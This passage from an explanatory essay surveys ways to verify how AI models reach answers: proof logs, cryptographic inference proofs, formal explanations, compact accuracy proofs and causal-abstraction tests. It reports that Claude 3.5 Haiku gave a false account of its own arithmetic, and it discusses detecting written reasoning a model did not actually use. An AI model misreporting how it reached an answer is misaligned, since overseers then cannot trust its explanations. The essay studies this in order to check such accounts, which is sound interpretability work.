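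According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI started the project on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set that includes this one. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related equations. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. The general approach came from two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

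Lean's verdict can't settle this dispute, but the prompts, the agents' messages and the dates of both might.

A finished proof can still give people who know the field clues about how the model found it. The newsletter writer mvidmar reports that the mathematician Steven Miller, after reading a proof about sphere packing from OpenAI's model, complained that it reuses an argument from his 2016 paper without citing it. A close resemblance is evidence that the model learned the argument from his paper, directly or through other texts, though a model could also find the same argument independently. Such borrowing may be common. Scientific American describes another of the company's proofs, of a conjecture known to be difficult, as a combination of methods that people had already tried.

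### What these histories leave out

A good log can rule out some explanations of how a network found a proof. The AlphaProof team stopped the system's main training before the 2024 olympiad problems came out, so the network can't have memorised their solutions. Memorisation is harder to rule out for the 2020 problem. The team kept Lean proofs of its test problems out of the training data, but acknowledges that the general web text may have included solutions in ordinary language. Liu and colleagues can't rule out memorisation either, because the developers of the two models they used have not released the training data.

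Ruling out a memorised solution still doesn't show how the network found a step. A complete record of AlphaProof's search would include every tactic the network suggested and the probability it assigned to each, but not how the network's activations produced those probabilities.

The log for Erdős problem 125 has the same limit. It records the sentence in which the model chose False and everything the system did afterwards. It can't show whether the model reached that answer during its five minutes of reasoning or before writing anything, as the smaller models studied by Cox and colleagues often seem to have done.

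Researchers with access to the networks could investigate this. AlphaProof's network is about the same size as the models in that study, and its search produces a long series of states to measure. For instance, researchers could test whether a probe can predict a later tactic from the activations at the start of a proof. If it can, they could change those activations and see whether the network still suggests the same tactic at the later step.

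## Proofs about the model's own computation

Most of the proofs so far have been about answers, not about artefacts or the processes that produced the answers. Some proofs come closer to describing a model's computation than a Lean file does. Logic solvers log their deductions as they run, and cryptographers can prove that a given model produces a given output. Other researchers prove which parts of an input determine a prediction, or that a network with given weights has at least a certain accuracy.

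### Logs from SAT solvers

A SAT solver is a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of several simple statements to hold. If no combination of true and false values satisfies every clause, the solver can write a log that proves this. *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (Heule, 2016) describes the log format that SAT competitions use to validate results, in which each line adds or deletes a clause.

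To check an added clause, the checker assumes that it is false and follows the consequences. If they lead to a contradiction, the clause must hold. The proof is complete when the log adds the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. Take four clauses about the statements A, B and C:

1. A or B
2. A or not B
3. not A or C
4. not A or not C

A solver might write this log:

- Add "B or C". If both were false, clause 1 would force A, and clause 3 would then force C.
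- Add "A". If A were false, clause 1 would force B and clause 2 would forbid it.
- Add the empty clause. A is true, so clause 3 forces C and clause 4 forbids it.

The log proves that no combination satisfies all four clauses, so the solver can't have overlooked one. The format also allows clauses that don't follow from the formula, provided adding them can't make a solvable formula unsolvable. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016) explains why a log that reaches the empty clause is still a correct proof.

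The log is an incomplete history of the solver's run. Solvers typically find new clauses by guessing values and reaching contradictions, but the format doesn't record the guesses. As with other certificates, someone could also have written the same lines by hand.

Trimming removes more of the history. *Trimming Graphs Using Clausal Proof Optimization* (2019) describes how the checker DRAT-trim works backwards from the empty clause and marks only the clauses needed to derive it. In the example, the empty clause depends on A and clauses 3 and 4, and A depends on clauses 1 and 2. Neither derivation uses "B or C", so the trimmed log leaves it out. The shorter log proves the same theorem, but a reader can't learn from it that the solver derived "B or C" first. The checker can often justify a line in several ways, and the order in which it follows consequences affects which clauses it keeps, so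 a trimmed log is partly a product of the checker.

### Cryptographic proofs that a model produced an output

A customer who uses a model on a company's computers sees only the text. The company could save money by running a smaller model than it advertises, and the customer might not notice. A cryptographic proof of inference rules this out without revealing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe three building blocks:

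- Commitment: the company publishes a short fingerprint of the weights, and can't change them afterwards without being caught.
- Sumcheck: most of a model's arithmetic consists of long sums. The customer's program sends random challenges, and each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 2²⁰ terms (about a million) takes 20 rounds. A false total almost never survives.
- Lookup: some functions are awkward to write as sums and products, so the company proves that each input and output of such a function appears together in a fixed table.

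The theorem is that some set of intermediate values leads from this input to this output by the model's arithmetic, using the committed weights. Checking the proof takes seconds, but producing it takes a lot of computation. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) and *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) report proofs for small models, while *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) reports proofs for parts of a run of a large one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives figures for zkLLM, a system from 2024. The zkGPT figure below comes from Xia and colleagues, who also list a commercial system called Attestable. The systems ran on different hardware, so the comparison is rough.

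| System | Model | Cost of proving | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388.3 seconds for one run | 2.36 seconds |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds for one run | – |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 174 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 (270 million) | 86 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| Seal, Then Sample | Llama-2-70B | 1,259 seconds for 5 of 163 parts | 46.3 seconds |
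| Attestable | Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 53 tokens a second | – |

Proving each new token separately would take far longer. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that zkLLM would need about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer from Llama-2-13B. DeepProve avoids this by certifying that the finished sequence is correct, instead of proving each step of its generation. The proof therefore comes after the text, and it shows what the model would produce, not whether the model ran on that occasion. Lim and Yong likewise note that in their system, a proof that a replay is correct isn't evidence that the original run took place. A company could resend an answer it had stored after serving an earlier customer and prove it afterwards.

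Lim and Yong also describe two gaps in what their proof covers. Their method needs whole-number arithmetic, so it applies to a converted version of the model, which chose the same next token as the original at about 85% of positions in their tests. To save time, they also prove only some of the run's 163 parts. The company commits to the values that pass between the parts before it learns which parts it must prove. It must always prove the first and last parts, and a random draw picks three of the other 161. If one of those 161 is false, the chance of catching it is 3/161, or 1.9%, and it would take 37 independent audits to reach an even chance of catching it.

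Even a proof that covers every activation in a run doesn't explain how the model reached its answer, because it doesn't identify which activations mattered or what they represent. Suppose Anthropic published such a proof for the conversation in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It would establish that the model's weights lead to "95" and then to its explanation that it carried the 1, but that explanation would still be false.

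A company can also prove how it obtained an explanation. *ExpProof* (2025) certifies that a stated algorithm computed the explanation from the committed weights. This stops the company from making up a convenient explanation, but the company can still certify a misleading one if the algorithm produced it.

### Proofs that part of the input was enough

Researchers in formal explanation try to prove which parts of an input were sufficient for a prediction. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, use the standard definition. Let f be the network, x the input, and Ω a set of altered inputs, such as copies of an image in which each pixel is slightly lighter or darker. A set X of input features explains the prediction if

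for every x′ in Ω: if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in X, then f(x′) gives the same prediction as f(x).

The explanation is minimal if it stops working when any one feature is removed.

For example, take three inputs a, b and c, each 0 or 1, and a network that outputs 1 if at least two of them are 1. Let Ω contain all eight possible inputs. For the input (1, 1, 0), the minimal explanation is {a, b}, because the output is 1 whenever a and b are both 1, whatever c is, and neither a nor b is enough alone.

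Two networks can compute this function in different ways. Both use ReLU, a standard operation that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged.

- The counting network adds the inputs to get s = a + b + c, and outputs ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2).
- The pairs network calculates p = ReLU(a + b − 1) + ReLU(a + c − 1) + ReLU(b + c − 1), and outputs p − ReLU(p − 1).

For (1, 1, 0), the counting network gets s = 2 and outputs 1 − 0 = 1. In the pairs network, only the unit for a and b is active, so p = 1 and the output is again 1. The pairs network detects that pair, while the counting network has no unit for any pair. But the two networks give the same output on all eight inputs, and the definition depends only on inputs and outputs, so any explanation that holds for one also holds for the other.

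The input (1, 1, 1) has three minimal explanations: {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) notes that one prediction can have several. Many programs search for an explanation by trying to discard features one at a time, and Boumazouza and colleagues point out that the order strongly affects the result. If the program tries c first, it discards c and returns {a, b}. The user might conclude that the network ignored c, when c is missing only because the program tried it first.

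If a formal explanation of an answer doesn't include a hint in the prompt, then changing the hint within Ω would not have changed the answer. The model may still have used the hint if it would have reached the same answer another way.

These proofs are also hard to scale. According to *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), checking whether a set of features is sufficient is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. By using approximations that may keep more features than necessary, Boumazouza and colleagues could explain predictions by a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on the small pictures in CIFAR-10.

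### Compact proofs of accuracy

The counting and pairs networks differ in their weights, so a proof that uses the weights can distinguish them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) built such proofs for 151 small transformers, the type of network that language models use. They trained each one to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs.

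Each theorem has the form

accuracy over all possible inputs ≥ b,

where a program calculates b from the network's weights. A general argument shows that the program never returns a figure above the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The full proof is this argument together with a record of running the program on one network, so its length depends mainly on how many operations the program needs.

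The simplest program tries all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. It gives the exact accuracy without requiring an understanding of the network, but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues studied how the networks work. They found that a network gives more attention to larger numbers, almost regardless of their order, and then copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so with the inputs 10, 12, 13 and 15, about 90% of the attention goes to 15.

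One shorter proof uses the fact that the network's output depends on a weighted average over the numbers it reads. The network therefore does no worse on an input with four different numbers than on the worst of certain simpler inputs, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. The program needs to check only those simpler inputs. Still shorter proofs work without checking those inputs one by one. They use the attention pattern and assume the worst case for whatever the pattern doesn't explain.

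| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Use the attention pattern as well | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The guaranteed accuracy falls quickly in the proofs after that, although the networks' actual accuracy doesn't change.

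The last column is Gross and colleagues' measure of how much an explanation leaves out. It counts the numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour fully, given the proof's assumptions. Across their 102 types of proof, those that left less unexplained tended to be shorter, partly because of how they define the measure. For the first proof, 2³⁰ is the number of possible inputs, 2²⁴, times the 64 scores the network calculates for each, so a longer list of cases automatically counts as less understanding.

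Another of their results is better evidence. Some of the proofs assume that attention depends only on how large a number is, which is truer of some networks than others. Among proofs of the same type, and so about the same length, the guarantee was higher for networks that fitted the assumption better. In the clearest case, how well a network fitted the assumption accounted for about 41% of the variation in the guarantee. The researchers also had trouble shortening the part of the proof about copying, which they did not fully understand.

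A short proof with a high guarantee is therefore evidence that the explanation behind it is accurate, because a wrong explanation leaves a lot unexplained, and the proof has to allow for the worst case in all of it. The theorem alone isn't evidence of this, since trying every input gives the best guarantee without using any explanation. A low guarantee doesn't show that the explanation is wrong, since the last two rows of the table use the same explanation of the network and differ only in the mathematics.

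The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. Suppose a calculation multiplies three quantities, and an explanation gets each one right to within 10%. In the worst case, the result is 33% too high (1.1³ = 1.331). With thirty such quantities, it could be about 17 times the correct value. The real errors may mostly cancel, but a proof can't use this unless someone can explain why. When the researchers simplified each of the matrices that determine attention, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. Their networks have a single layer, whereas large language models have dozens. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up, and suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees.

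Others have since taken up the approach. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism for accuracy and simplicity, and cites further work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies related methods to circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. In experiments on image models, its algorithms found circuits that provably agree with the full network over a continuous range of inputs, or over a range of activations patched into the network. Such a proof is about a network's internal parts, so its result can differ between two networks that compute the same function.

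### Testing a derivation against a network

None of these proofs starts from the model's own account. To compare an account with a network, researchers use causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. Barez and colleagues count an explanation as faithful only if it is a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation. The written steps serve as the algorithm, and they have to match the network when it runs normally and when someone changes an intermediate value in both the steps and the network.

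Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the condition as an equation. Write L for the network, H for the algorithm, i for a change to the network and ω(i) for the matching change to the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

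τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every change i under consideration. In other words, we get the same result whether we change the network, run it and translate, or make the matching change to the algorithm and run that.

The usual change is an interchange intervention, a form of patching. Researchers run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source. They copy an intermediate value from the source run into the base run and let the base run finish. They then do the same with the corresponding value in the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the change.

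Suppose a network adds three numbers a, b and c, and the stated derivation is "add a and b to get S, then add c". Take 1, 2, 3 as the base and 10, 20, 40 as the source. In the algorithm, S is 30 in the source run, so the base run should now end with 30 + 3 = 33. Here are two networks that always add correctly:

| Network | Hidden units | Output after copying from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Left-first | h₁ = a + b, h₂ = c | h₁: 30 + 3 = 33 |
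| Right-first | h₁ = a, h₂ = b + c | h₁: 10 + 5 = 15; h₂: 1 + 60 = 61; both: 70 |

The derivation 1 + 2 = 3, 3 + 3 = 6 is a valid proof of the answer whichever network produced it, but it matches only the left-first network's computation. This match can be proved, because for any base input a, b, c and any source input a′, b′, c′, copying h₁ from the source run into the base run gives (a′ + b′) + c, as in the algorithm. So for a small enough network, it is possible to prove that an account is faithful.

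In the right-first network, the test fails however we translate the hidden units. The source 10, 30, 30 produces the same hidden values as 10, 20, 40, namely 10 and 60, but its first two numbers add up to 40 instead of 30, so the hidden units don't contain the value of S.

A third network passes the test too easily. Its hidden units hold a, b and c separately, and it adds all three in one step, so it never computes a + b or b + c along the way. The theory allows a variable in the algorithm to correspond to several units, so we can let S correspond to the units for a and b. Copying both gives 10 + 20 + 3 = 33, as the derivation predicts. The rival derivation "add b and c first" also passes, because copying the units for b and c gives 1 + 20 + 40 = 61. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where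 the network represents each variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that there can be more than one way to match an algorithm's variables to a network.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

In large networks, the information about one variable is usually spread over many units. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, a reversible function that recodes the activations as a new set of variables. They swap one of the new variables between runs and then convert back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm for a task matches almost any network that solves it. They make five assumptions:

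- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all pieces of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every output is reachable from some activations in every layer.
- The network's units can be grouped in an order that fits the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces different activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input from them and calculate whatever intermediate value the algorithm needs. After the swap, the map can select activations that lead to the required output. The map then does the calculation that researchers attribute to the network. The result does not apply to the right-first network, which mixes b and c and so breaks the second assumption, but Sutter and colleagues think that real networks come close to meeting that assumption.

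Their experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not do the task. In one test, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm works out the order of the names and then picks one. With a complex map, this algorithm matched language models perfectly even when their weights were random. An untrained model has no method for finding the recipient, so a perfect match can't be evidence that a model has one.

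One reply is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate or stretch the activations but can't store a table of cases. In the same experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect match only for a fully trained model, as we would hope. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks don't always do so.

Another reply is to test the map on new cases. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues also think that generalisation and prediction are the best guides to which mappings to allow. They point out that philosophers met a similar problem decades ago. In early theories, a physical system carries out a computation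 if some mapping connects the system's states to those of the computation. Many philosophers came to see this as too permissive because of a series of "triviality arguments".

Neither reply is enough. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also produce false matches. Suppose a language model correctly writes "is" after a singular noun and "are" after a plural one. If we add a neuron that records whether the noun is masculine or feminine but doesn't connect to anything later, it can't affect the output, so it would be false to say that the model chooses the verb by gender.

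A linear map can still make gender appear to affect the verb's number. Suppose the model's signal for number, n, is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and the new neuron's value, g, is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". The map recodes these as u = n + g and v = n − g. For "the man", u = −4 and v = 2. For "the woman", u = 2 and v = −4. If we copy u from the second run into the first, both u and v are 2. Converting back gives n = (u + v)/2 = 2, so the model writes "are" after "the man", even though the two runs differed only in gender.

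Testing new sentences would not expose this mistake, because the neuron and the number signal would respond to new nouns in the same way. *Parasite Features* reports false matches of this kind in trained models, on grammatical agreement and on two-digit addition, the kind of task for which Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its explanation about carrying. It concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account. A match is more convincing if the researchers identified the relevant activations independently, for example with an attribution graph, than if they trained a map to make the swap succeed.

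Barez and colleagues propose applying interchange interventions to written reasoning by finding the activations that correspond to each step and testing whether they affect later steps and the answer. A step usually covers many words, whereas most current methods analyse one token at a time, and precise interventions may change more of the meaning than intended. Because these tests require a lot of computation, Barez and colleagues also suggest using them to train a model that needs less computation to detect reasoning the original model did not use. That model would read only the text, so it might learn which kinds of reasoning are likely to be unused, but like a proof checker, it could not distinguish a proof the original model used from an identical one it did not.
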